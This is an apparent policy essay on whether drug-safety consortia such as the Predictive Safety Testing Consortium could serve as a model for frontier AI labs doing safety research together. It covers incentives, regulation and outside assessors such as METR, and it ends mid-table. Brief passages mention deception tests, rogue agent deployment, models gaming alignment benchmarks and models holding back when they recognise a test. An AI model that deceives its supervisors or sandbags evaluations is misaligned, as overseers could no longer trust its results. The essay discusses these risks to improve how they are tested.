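# Can drug safety consortia be a model for joint AI safety research? The differences that matter

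## How drug safety consortia work and what copying them in AI would involve

A drug safety consortium is a standing body in which rival drug companies, usually with regulators advising, share data or costs to improve safety testing. The companies work together to find out whether a test can reliably show that a drug is doing harm, but they still compete over the drugs themselves. Some people who worry about harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) want frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, to pool their safety research in a similar way.

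Whether that could work depends on why it works among drug companies, which are not known for sharing. The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium (PSTC), which began in 2006, is a useful case because its kidney injury project has run long enough to produce results, and both the companies and the regulators documented it in detail.

### Why drug companies shared their kidney tests

Many drugs can injure the kidney. After an animal study, a pathologist can examine the kidney under a microscope. That isn't possible with volunteers in a trial, so doctors rely on biomarkers, measurable signs in the body that show injury, disease or response to a drug. The usual one for the kidney is serum creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys stop clearing it. Doctors have used it since about 1917, according to the review *Biomarkers of Acute Kidney Injury*.

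Half of kidney function is gone before either standard blood test, creatinine or blood urea nitrogen (BUN), goes up, according to *Improving Safety Testing By Qualification of New Biomarkers* (2008) by Janet Woodcock, then deputy commissioner of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Creatinine also varies with age, muscle mass and diet, as *Oxidative Stress-Driven Mechanisms and Biomarkers of Drug-Induced Nephrotoxicity* points out, so a mild injury can be hard to tell from ordinary variation.

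This costs companies money as well as putting volunteers at risk. When animal studies hint at kidney damage, trial designers keep human doses well below the harmful range. The FDA's *Qualification Decision and Executive Summary* for a later kidney test acknowledges that such caution may keep them from trying doses high enough for the drug to work. A test that caught injury while it was still reversible would let a company raise the dose with more confidence or give up on a bad drug sooner. At the time, more than nine in ten experimental drugs failed after reaching human testing, the Arizona Daily Star reported, citing the FDA.

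Some companies already had better tests. Woodcock's slides note that firms had developed biomarkers in-house and not shared them. The FDA's founding announcement, Drug Discovery Online's *FDA And The Critical Path Institute Announce Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* (2006), says these in-house tests were of limited value to the FDA because no independent party had validated them, which also limited their value to the companies. For the FDA to give a company's kidney test much weight, other people had to reproduce it, and those best equipped to do so worked for the company's rivals.

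The Critical Path Institute (C-Path) brought them together. C-Path is a non-profit in Tucson whose founding partners were the FDA, the University of Arizona and the research institute SRI International. Eight drug companies joined at the start: Bristol-Myers Squibb, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Novartis, Pfizer, Roche and Schering-Plough. The FDA advised but did not become a member. Each company agreed to describe its methods and to try out another company's, to see whether the results held up in a different laboratory. C-Path collected and summarised the comparisons and passed them to the FDA.

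C-Path announced seven more members that November. By 2015 there were eighteen, according to *The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* (Sauer, Walker and Porter, 2015), an account by C-Path's own staff. Members paid a fee and contributed staff time, studies and other in-kind support. An FDA grant covered part of the budget.

Between June 2007 and January 2008 the consortium sent the FDA and its European counterpart data on seven proteins in urine. Albumin, β2-microglobulin and total protein were already widely known as kidney markers. The newer four were clusterin, trefoil factor 3, cystatin C and KIM-1 (kidney injury molecule-1). The European Medicines Agency's *Final Conclusions on the Pilot Joint EMEA/FDA VXDS Experience* (2009) lists 19 short rat studies from Novartis, 20 from Merck and 4 from the FDA's own scientists. So two companies, out of a membership in the teens, provided 39 of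 the 43 studies.

The scientists gave rats drugs that harm the kidney, and some that do not, then compared the level of each protein with the damage visible under the microscope. They scored each test by a figure that runs from 0.5 to 1. It is the chance that a randomly chosen injured animal has a higher reading than a randomly chosen uninjured one, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Novartis's rats gave these scores, separately for damage to the tubules (the fine tubes that turn filtered fluid into urine) and to the glomeruli (the filters themselves):

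| Test | Tubule damage | Glomerulus damage |
|---|---|---|
| Serum creatinine (old) | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| BUN (old) | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| KIM-1 | 0.89 | |
| Clusterin | 0.85 | |
| Total protein | | 0.86 |
| β2-microglobulin | | 0.89 |
| Cystatin C | | 0.90 |

Creatinine detected glomerular damage barely better than chance, though only 41 of the animals in that comparison had such damage. The regulators accepted the seven proteins as an addition to the old tests for detecting sudden drug-induced kidney injury in animal studies. They did not accept them for following an injury over time, because the data did not show how well the proteins tracked recovery. They also complained that much of the evidence was retrospective and that pathologists had scored only one section of one kidney per animal.

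In a decision of this kind, called a qualification, a regulator formally agrees that companies may rely on a test for a stated purpose in any drug programme. The FDA announced its decision in June 2008, and Japan's regulator followed in 2010. Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA, EMA to Consider Additional Drug Safety Test Results* (2008) reported that no group of drug companies had jointly proposed safety tests to the FDA and the EMA before. Use of the new tests stayed voluntary, but a company that ran them had to give the FDA the results, which is a small reason not to run them.

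Extending the work from rats to people took another ten years. In 2011 the consortium partnered with the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, a US charity that raises money for medical research, on a four-year, $4 million project. Six drug companies and C-Path paid for the work, according to C-Path's *FNIH Biomarkers Consortium and Critical Path Institute Achieve the First Ever Qualification* (2018). The FDA received the full package on 22 January 2018 and qualified the test on 25 July, according to its *Qualification Determination* (2018). It was the first safety biomarker the agency had qualified for use in human trials.

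The new test combines six urinary proteins. Clusterin, cystatin C and KIM-1 carry over from the rat work. The others are osteopontin and two proteins that go by the abbreviations NAG and NGAL. A trial team measures all six in each volunteer before and after dosing, divides each reading by the creatinine in the same urine sample, and works out how many times each has risen. It then takes the geometric mean of the six ratios:

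$$CM = (r_1 \times r_2 \times r_3 \times r_4 \times r_5 \times r_6)^{1/6}$$

The composite is 2 if all six proteins double, but also if one rises 64-fold and the other five don't change, which is one reason to look at the individual readings too. The team averages the composite in the same way across everyone who received the same dose and compares the result with a threshold for a group of that size. A result above the threshold means that the group no longer looks like healthy, untreated people, and the doctors need to find out why.

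The FDA allowed the composite for one narrow context of use, which specifies exactly how, when and for what a qualified test may be used. Companies may use it alongside the old tests in first-stage trials on healthy volunteers, when there is already reason to fear that a drug injures the kidney's tubules. They may not use it to monitor an individual. This caution was justified because the evidence was thin. It came from 76 healthy people who took no drug and 39 cancer patients, 13 of whom developed kidney injury from their treatment, and nobody had checked the thresholds against a second set of data. A follow-up panel is now under review, and the FDA asked in its *Qualification Plan Determination Letter* (2024) for more evidence that the measurements are good enough for decisions about a single person.

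That is a real but modest result for twelve years of work. Membership has since shrunk. C-Path's *Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* page for 2026 lists five companies, two of which, Roche and Genentech, belong to the same group.

### Five conditions that helped

People in the drug industry call this sort of work precompetitive, meaning that rivals agree to share it because none of them expects to win customers by keeping it private. *Pre-Competition*, by the law professors Contreras and Vertinsky (2016), collected definitions from companies and US health agencies and found no single accepted one. It also warns that US antitrust law does not recognise the category. The same work can become precompetitive over time. Companies kept the kidney tests private in 2005 and shared the same tests in 2007, because what they could expect to gain from sharing had changed.

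The case suggests that five conditions made sharing worthwhile. One success cannot prove that all five were necessary, and the kidney project met some of them only partly.

To begin with, someone wanted the result. The FDA helped to create C-Path, said publicly what was wrong with in-house tests and offered a formal decision at the end of the process. It never made the new proteins compulsory, so the demand did not come from a legal requirement to use them. It came from companies that wanted evidence the regulator would accept, and from a regulator willing to say what it would accept. (How a test gets through qualification, and what could play the regulator's part in AI, is a subject in itself.)

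The members could also share without losing their market, because a better kidney test did not let Merck sell Novartis's drugs or Novartis sell Merck's. When a regulator approves a drug, one company profits, but when it qualifies a biomarker, every developer gains (Sauer et al.). The FDA's 2018 decision lets any drug developer use the composite without submitting the evidence again, so companies that never paid a fee can free-ride.

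A company can lose a great deal if it has to share internal data to build a safety test, even if the finished test does it no harm. This risk was small in the kidney project. The two harmful drugs that Novartis, Merck and the FDA all tested were cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug, and gentamicin, an antibiotic. Both had been on the market for decades, and rivals could learn little about a company's plans from how they affected rats. Members did later test some proprietary drug candidates in a project on pancreatic injury. Pooling toxicology data on companies' own compounds is harder and needs more protection. Sauer and colleagues blame slow progress, even in this favourable setting, partly on companies that withheld data because they worried about their competitive position and their liability if a drug proved unsafe.

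Kidneys also stayed the same while the consortium worked. A protein that leaked from damaged tubules in 2007 still leaked from them in 2018, so although the decade of slow work was annoying and expensive, it did not go out of date.

Finally, the members could publish. Woodcock's slides record a commitment to make the data public, and C-Path's *Critical Path Institute's Predictive Safety Testing Consortium Announces Special Issue* (2010) announced that *Nature Biotechnology* had carried ten papers from the project in May 2010. Outside scientists could check the work, and companies that had not taken part could learn to use the tests. It is hard to see how anyone could use a better test for kidney damage to do harm.

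### What the AI version would consist of

Joint AI safety research is research by two or more rival labs on preventing harm from AI models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the main forms it could take. Labs could write shared tests, so that safety claims about different models are comparable. They could test each other's models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in a 2025 pilot, on the theory that outsiders notice what a model's own makers miss. They could share reports of accidents and near misses. They could also exchange methods, such as ways to train a model to be honest or to measure whether it is. The paper also mentions sharing computing power for safety work and jointly building models solely for testing.

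Some of this already happens through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit whose members share some safety and security information under an agreement announced in 2025. Felstead is more interested in direct dealings between labs, which he thinks allow closer technical work and binding commitments.

His list also includes an agreement to pause development when a model crosses some danger threshold. A pause would limit what the labs build, whereas joint research adds to what they know and leaves each of them free to decide what to build and when to sell it. Drug safety consortia, including PSTC's kidney project, offer no precedent for a pause, since PSTC's members never agreed to hold back a drug.

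The closest match to the kidney project is a shared test. A test of whether a model deceives the people supervising it would work roughly as KIM-1 does, by warning of a harm that is hard to see directly. Cross-testing resembles the agreement to try out one another's methods, but a lab that submits to it gives others access to its product, while a PSTC member handed over a laboratory procedure. Incident sharing is even less similar, because a report of what went wrong may also reveal how the lab builds and runs its models. How closely exchanging methods matches the drug model depends on the method. Whether the drug model fits therefore has to be judged for each project, rather than for AI safety research as a whole.

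### When a firm joins

Companies join these ventures one at a time, each for its own reasons, so the useful test is one that a single firm could apply. A firm joins when the shared result is worth more to it than what it would get by staying out, after subtracting cost, lost competitive edge, legal risk and harm from leaks. In symbols, it joins if

$$V_{in} - (C + E + L + H) > V_{out}$$

where $V_{in}$ is what the firm can expect from the result as a member, $V_{out}$ is what it can expect as an outsider, and the four letters in brackets stand for the four deductions in the order just given. "Worth" need not mean only money. If a lab's directors care about preventing a disaster for its own sake, that counts too.

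People tend to forget about $V_{out}$, the value a company gets without joining. Any drug developer may use the qualified kidney composite, so an outsider gets most of the benefit without contributing. A member gains a better chance that the test will exist at all, and some influence over which tests the group studies.

This example applies the rule with invented figures. A lab is considering joining a venture to build a shared test for deception. A test that customers and governments trust would be worth $40 million to the lab. The venture has a 70 percent chance of success with the lab's help and a 50 percent chance without it, and it will publish the test whether or not the lab joins. The lab can therefore expect $28 million (70 percent of 40) as a member, before costs, and $20 million as an outsider. Joining would cost it $7 million: $3 million for staff and computing, $2 million for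 its lost competitive edge, and $1 million each for legal risk and leaks. That leaves $21 million, only $1 million more than it could expect as an outsider, so the lab narrowly decides to join.

Now suppose the lab's engineers point out that the work would show rivals how the lab trains its models, and the estimate for lost edge rises from $2 million to $4 million. Membership is now worth $19 million and the lab stays out, even though the test is as valuable as before. The lab might still join if there were an honest broker, a neutral third party that holds rivals' confidential data and releases only what they agreed to. C-Path plays a similar role. If a broker brings the lost edge back down to $2 million and costs the lab $500,000, membership is worth $20.5 million and the lab joins. If the broker costs $2 million, the lab stays out unless a government or a foundation pays for it.

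Real firms will not know these numbers this precisely, and the margins in the example are deliberately thin. The rule is still useful because it shows what a remedy has to change. A broker reduces the loss from sharing secrets, and a grant reduces cost. Neither helps if no customer or government would trust the deception test, because the test would then be worth nothing to members or outsiders, and a lab could only lose by joining. Such a venture needs a customer or government that wants the test.

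The same reasoning separates the differences between drugs and AI that matter most from those that are only inconvenient. A difference defeats the model if it removes one of the five conditions and neither the members nor a government can supply a substitute. It can be designed around if a substitute exists and, counting the burden of the substitute, the rule still favours joining for enough firms to do the work. The number of firms needed varies a great deal. Two companies did most of the kidney project's animal studies, so the project could succeed even if the others contributed little. An AI venture that only needs a good test written might also manage with two willing labs, but one that promises to cross-test every leading model fails if one leading lab refuses.

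## Finding a regulator or buyer who requires the evidence

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, and the FDA requires evidence about the drug's safety. So every drug company has a use for a test whose results the FDA will accept. AI labs have no close equivalent. Several governments now ask them for safety evidence, but the labs mostly choose their own tests, and no government has publicly told all of them that a particular test is sufficient.

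The difference shows in what the two industries spend. Schons, in *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, estimates that safety and quality work accounts for 50 to 90 percent of the cost of developing a drug, compared with a low single-digit percentage at AI companies. For a drug that costs $1 billion to develop, Schons attributes about $335 million to clinical trials, $225 million to laboratory and animal work, $330 million to candidates that failed, and $100 million to manufacturing, much of it quality control. The top of the range seems too high, because clinical trials also test whether a drug works, and many candidates fail because they don't work. The AI figure is even less reliable, because it rests on unnamed insiders and a rough guess at what ChatGPT cost. But the gap is so wide that drug companies would still come out as spending a larger share on safety even if both numbers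 were badly off.

Companies pool safety testing costs when those costs are a large part of their budgets. Suppose a shared method cuts the cost of safety testing by a tenth. A drug company that spends half its research budget on testing would save 5 percent of that budget, while an AI lab that spends 3 percent would save 0.3 percent, which is unlikely to justify the legal work of joining a consortium.

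### How one decision serves every company

Qualifying a test takes three submissions under a procedure Congress wrote into law in 2016. The consortium first sends a letter of intent that names the biomarker and proposes a context of use. If the FDA accepts the letter, the consortium submits a qualification plan describing the studies it will run and how it will judge them, so the two sides can agree on what evidence would be enough before anyone pays for it. The consortium then submits the full data package, and the FDA decides whether companies may rely on the test.

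Much depends on the wording of the context of use. Sauer and colleagues give a hypothetical one that PSTC's muscle group drafted for a set of new proteins. A company would measure the proteins in early human trials of a drug that had injured muscle in animals, alongside the usual blood test for creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle. A protein level far from the threshold would count as a sign of injury even if creatine kinase looked normal. If the proteins did not change, the trial team could raise the dose with more confidence.

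That statement doesn't depend on whose drug it is, so one decision can serve every company whose drug meets the conditions. Each company would still have to show that its own drug is safe. Qualification brings no patent or exclusive period, so members get no head start over companies that contributed nothing.

Companies still have reasons to pay. A firm whose most promising drugs keep injuring muscle will not want to wait while others study the liver, and it will want a say in how the context of use is worded. Its staff will also know how to run the test by the time the FDA decides. The benefit grows with the number of drugs a company is developing. A firm with thirty may use the test often enough to gain from paying for it, even if smaller rivals get it for free. This is probably part of why two very large companies were willing to supply most of the kidney studies.

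### The qualification programme attracts less work than drug approval does

The qualification programme has a poor record. *The Biomarker Qualification Program*, an analysis by the US drug-policy non-profit Friends of Cancer Research, counted 99 projects in the FDA's databases on 1 July 2025. The FDA had accepted 61 of them into the programme and qualified eight, all of which were reviewed before the three-stage procedure took effect. Almost half of the accepted projects had not got past the letter of intent.

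The FDA then qualified three more biomarkers in November and December 2025, its first since 2018, which brought the total to 11, according to AgencyIQ's *With new incubator, FDA aims to bolster biomarker capabilities*. Safety tests made up 30 percent of the 61 accepted projects, or about 18, and four of the eight that had succeeded by July 2025. That is a success rate of more than one in five, against fewer than one in ten for other projects. The difference is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to copy the drug model for AI safety research, but four successes in each group are too few to support much confidence.

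Some of the failures must come from the science, since many promising biomarkers turn out not to work, and some of the 61 projects were still young. But the incentives are also weak, and free-riding is only part of the reason, according to Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026). A company can instead ask the FDA to accept a biomarker for one drug only, during that drug's ordinary review, which is often faster and keeps the company's data private. Companies are also unsure whether the FDA staff who review individual drugs will rely on a qualified biomarker without asking for more evidence.

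This helps explain why PSTC's own staff, Sauer and colleagues, write that pharmaceutical companies drive most safety biomarker consortia and that these are "encouraged by health authorities", which is weaker than a requirement. Woodcock, the former FDA official, put the problem more bluntly in a 2016 video quoted by AgencyIQ: "there's really no one in charge of developing them". In May 2026 the FDA took on some of the job itself, announcing an "incubator" that will gather biomarker data from many sources, starting with the kidney. It also asked companies for human data that they had never submitted.

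Drug approval and qualification therefore create demand for different things. Approval requires a company to produce evidence about its own drug, and a private test will often satisfy the reviewers. Qualification, which is voluntary, makes a shared test worth more than a private one. A law requiring every AI lab to produce safety evidence would work like drug approval. It would not by itself give labs a reason to build a test together, because each could keep using its own. To give them that reason, an authority would also have to announce that it will accept a given test, used in a given way, from any lab.

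### Who asks AI labs for evidence in December 2026

The European Union comes closest to requiring this evidence. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised protocols, reduce any serious risks they find and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could start fining companies for breaches from August 2026. A code of practice the Commission published in 2025 describes one way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused. A lab that follows the code writes its own safety framework, chooses state-of-the-art evaluations, normally brings in an outside evaluator and reports the results to the EU's AI Office.

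So far this resembles drug approval, except that no one has the power to hold back every product until it is approved. But the Act also contains something like qualification. European standards bodies can write a harmonised standard, and any company that follows it is legally presumed to have met the duties the standard covers, even if the company had no part in writing it. The code fills the gap until a standard exists. If a consortium built a good test for a dangerous capability, a harmonised standard would be the most obvious legal way for one decision to serve all the labs.

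US states require less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model, and report serious incidents to the state. Each developer decides how to test, but must explain how it takes account of national and international standards and of best practices the industry agrees on. A lab that ignored a widely used shared test might therefore have to explain why. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is broadly similar.

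An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The order gives officials no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). But by October, Conner (2026) was describing the arrangement as licensing in all but name in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. Both descriptions may be right, since a lab that depends on the government's goodwill could treat a request as a requirement.

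In August the government finished its framework for testing these models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Which models it covers was still an open question when Conner wrote. The secrecy would be a serious obstacle for a consortium, because nobody can design a test to satisfy criteria they have not seen. A context of use works because every company can read it and plan its research around it.

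In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) also made promises directly to the White House by signing the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor check whether they work, and form a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The accord left open the possibility of turning these steps into law later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

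Deadlines followed in December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for auditors to finish. The bigger weakness for a shared test is that each auditor will check a company against that company's own standards, so six companies could pass their audits with different ideas of what is dangerous.

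*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress that would go further. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill for independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The revised version has no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require labs to get approval before they release an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing under both bills.

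The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the labs to test models before the labs use them, even internally, and would require models to meet government standards. It looks the most like drug regulation of the three, because a regulator that writes the standard and runs the tests has a strong reason to settle on one method. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

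| Source of demand | Must labs comply? | Can one test count for every lab? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for the most powerful models | Yes in principle, through a harmonised standard |
| California and New York laws | Yes, in New York from January 2027 | No, each lab describes its own methods |
| US pre-release review | Not formally | Unknown, because the framework is secret |
| White House accord | No | No, each lab has its own standards and auditor |
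| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yes, but without binding safety standards | Depends on the testing organisations |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Yes, with approval before release | Depends on the testing organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Yes, with government standards | Probably |

### Outside assessors as a private substitute

Labs do let outsiders examine them. The best-known examiner is METR, a non-profit that measures what frontier models can do and how risky they are. In October 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their makers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such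 harm. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the company's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in risk.

An FDA reviewer who made the same criticism of a drug company's safety tests could ask for better ones and hold up the drug until the company provided them. METR could only publish its criticism, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic used neither right, and METR published the criticism in full.

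METR worked from a single document for that review but has since gained far more access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would get access much like an employee's, and that Anthropic could redact some details but not veto what they published. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four groups, including METR, each with its own scope.

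More access has not produced more public evidence. METR spent part of the autumn inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR state its overall conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The kidney project depended on companies repeating one another's work, but a rival lab that reads METR's conclusion cannot repeat the work behind it.

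In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the critic SE Gyges (2026) doubts that any of this is a real check, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic socially, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic could not take back. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a building that also hosts lab employees. The October review is some evidence that METR does not go easy on its friends. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because access under a private agreement lasts only as long as the lab wants it to.

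For a consortium, the most promising piece of METR's work is one that attracted less argument. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise run in those months at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed rogue deployment, in which AI agents run inside a company without its knowledge or control. So four rivals can take part in the same assessment, though this is not the usual practice. OpenAI, for example, asks outside teams to "apply their own methods" (*strengthening safety with external testing*). Using varied methods is a sensible way to look for unexpected problems, but it does not let anyone compare one lab's model with another's.

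### What a context of use for an AI test might look like

A regulator or auditor who wanted to accept one test for everyone would need a statement of what it was accepting. The draft statement below follows PSTC's muscle example and covers a test of whether a model can break into computer networks by itself. The numbers are only illustrative.

| | Muscle proteins (PSTC's example) | Network intrusion test (draft) |
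|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this drug injuring muscle? | Can this model break into a company's network with no human help? |
| When to use it | In early trials, if the drug injured muscle in animals | Before release, or before wide use inside the lab, if the model passes a cheaper screening test |
| Use alongside | Creatine kinase | Expert testers who work with the model by hand |
| Method | Measure the proteins in people who took the drug | Switch off the model's refusals and filters, then give it one attempt at each of 300 unfamiliar networks, with fixed tools and a fixed computing budget |
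| Warning | A level far from the threshold | Any complete break-in that a reviewer confirms |
| Clean result | No significant muscle injury at the doses tested | 95 percent confidence that the model succeeds on fewer than 1 in 100 such networks |
| Not evidence about | Higher doses | The lab's safeguards, other kinds of attack, larger budgets or later versions of the model |

The figure of 300 comes from a rule of thumb that Schons borrows from statistics. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that it fails all of $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that equal to 5 percent gives

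$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

so ruling out a success rate of 1 in 100 takes about 300 clean attempts, and 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. Schons applies the rule to teams of people who try to misuse a model with about $1 million each, and arrives at $3 billion for one study. Automated attempts would cost a tiny fraction of that, which is a good reason to begin with a test that needs no human attackers.

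A clean result would still be weaker evidence than it sounds. A model that succeeds on 1 network in 100 would get into at least one of 100 targets 63 percent of the time, and a criminal can easily try 100 targets. The arithmetic also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the 300 networks are near copies of ten designs, the test is evidence about those ten designs and little else.

Someone would also have to validate the test. PSTC gave rats drugs known to harm the kidney and checked whether the proteins rose. The equivalent here would be to run the test on older models whose abilities are well known from real use, including some that can carry out such attacks and some that can't, and check whether it distinguishes the two groups.

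Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing labs has got ahead of the science, which is a serious objection to doing any of this now. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and when a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training just taught it to game the benchmark. If a regulator approved a bad test, labs would optimise for it and everyone would feel safer than they should.

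This objection is stronger against tests of what a model would try to do than against tests of what it can do. A confirmed break-in shows that the model can break in, whatever it was trying to do. A clean result is less reliable because a model might hold back if it recognised a test, so the draft keeps the expert testers. For less mature tests, drug regulators have an option short of qualification. Since 2014 the FDA and its European counterpart have issued Letters of Support, which describe a biomarker as promising and encourage companies to collect data on it, without letting anyone rely on it yet. An AI regulator could do the same with little effort.

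### Who could supply the missing demand

In the invented example of the deception test, joining raised the chance of success by 20 percentage points and left the lab only $1 million better off. If an announcement that regulators will accept the test doubles its value to $80 million, those 20 points are worth $16 million, and the lab comes out $9 million ahead after paying the $7 million cost of membership. Outsiders can still use the test for free, so firm demand also makes free-riding more profitable. But it increases the profit from joining by more, provided that each member's help improves the odds of success.

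Law could create demand of this size, and Europe already has the means to do so. A consortium could ask the standards bodies there to build a standard around a validated test, though they might refuse or take years. In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would help a shared test most, but it is a draft with a single Republican backer, and planning a venture around its passage would be rash.

Ordinary customers are a weaker source of demand for this evidence. A bank that buys an AI model wants to know whether the model will leak account details or mislead the bank's staff, and it might well pay more for one that had passed a respected test for either problem. It has much less reason to pay for proof that the model can't help a stranger attack somebody else. Schons notes that drugs have little or no history of harming people who don't take them, whereas many of the worst fears about AI concern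 bystanders. A government that buys AI has more reason to require such proof because it is also responsible for bystanders, and it could write a test into its contracts without waiting for a new law.

Insurers care about losses their clients would have to pay for, so they have little reason to assess the risk of a model harming third parties if the lab is unlikely to be liable. The SAFE AI Act would change this by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. Insurers might then require tests for fairly common accidents with bearable losses. They would be less useful against catastrophes, because neither a lab nor its insurer can sensibly price a loss big enough to bankrupt them both.

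The remaining option is the assessors, who are the quickest to organise. The six companies in the White House accord are all supposed to have an auditor by the end of December. If those auditors agreed on one test, with one written context of use, it would count at all six companies without any new law. The labs would have to allow it, and any of them could later back out, so the arrangement would be temporary, though a regulator might eventually adopt it. The auditors would lose some freedom to look for problems in their own way, unless they ran the shared test in addition to their other work.

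Anyone deciding whether to back a project can find out early whether a regulator or buyer would use the evidence. Before the research starts, they can ask a regulator, an auditor or a large government buyer to state in writing which test it means, what evidence would persuade it, and what it would do differently after a clean result or a warning. A conditional answer is enough, since the FDA gives nothing firmer when it accepts a qualification plan. If none of them will put even that in writing, the work may still be worth funding as research, but the labs will need another reason to join.

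## Judging whether a few close rivals will cooperate

Even if a regulator promises to accept a shared test, each lab still has to build it with the companies most likely to take its customers. Drug companies rarely face that problem so directly. PSTC had 18 corporate members in 2011, including Abbott, Amgen, Novartis and Sanofi (Camercon, *C-Path And The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*, 2011). Some members were direct competitors. Pfizer, Merck and AstraZeneca, for example, all sold statins, which lower cholesterol. But a cancer drug can't replace a statin, so most of a member's products didn't threaten most other members.

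The thirteen drug companies in eTOX, a European project that began in 2010, pooled animal studies of their own compounds to train software that predicts whether a new drug will be toxic. The non-profit Lhasa Limited acted as honest broker, according to *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction* (Cases, Briggs and colleagues, 2014). By August 2014 the database held 1,403 compounds. For 37 percent of them, the other companies could see what the compound did to animals but not its chemical structure.

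The FMF's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They aren't all independent rivals, since Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. But the leading products are close substitutes. In November 2026 the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied on an independent index of capability and had the same list price, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from a16z, cites a panel of about 1,000 companies in which around 85 percent used OpenAI and nearly 55 percent used Anthropic, so at least two in five must have used both. Those companies can move work from one lab to the other fairly easily.

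### How concentrated the AI market is

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). They square each firm's percentage market share and add the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. US antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

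Estimates for AI range from well below that threshold to far above it. The lowest comes from Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, who used traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found a score almost twice as high a few months earlier. Du calls the market moderately concentrated, but only under an older threshold of 2,500.

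Surveys of business customers disagree even about which lab is ahead. *Change in Enterprise LLM API Market Share*, by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, ranked Anthropic first in mid-2025, OpenAI second and Google third. The a16z survey put OpenAI well ahead. The results differ partly because Menlo counted usage and a16z counted spending.

Revenue gives another estimate. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts sales in August 2026 at $65 billion a year for Anthropic and more than $40 billion for OpenAI, in a generative AI market approaching $200 billion. Those two shares produce an index of about 1,450, before counting Google or the rest. Anthropic's sales have since grown to about $81 billion a year (Parekh) and OpenAI's to about $50 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

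| What the source measured | Largest share | HHI | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic on OpenRouter, July 2026 (Akimitsu) | 19% | 1,149 | Customers who go straight to a lab |
| Model services, early 2026 (Du) | 34% | 2,086 | Most of the growth in 2026 |
| Business usage, mid-2025 (Menlo Ventures) | 32% | About 2,130, from the published shares | Consumers, and everything since |
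| Business spending, about the end of 2025 (a16z) | 56% | At least 3,136, from the top share alone | All but 100 very large companies |
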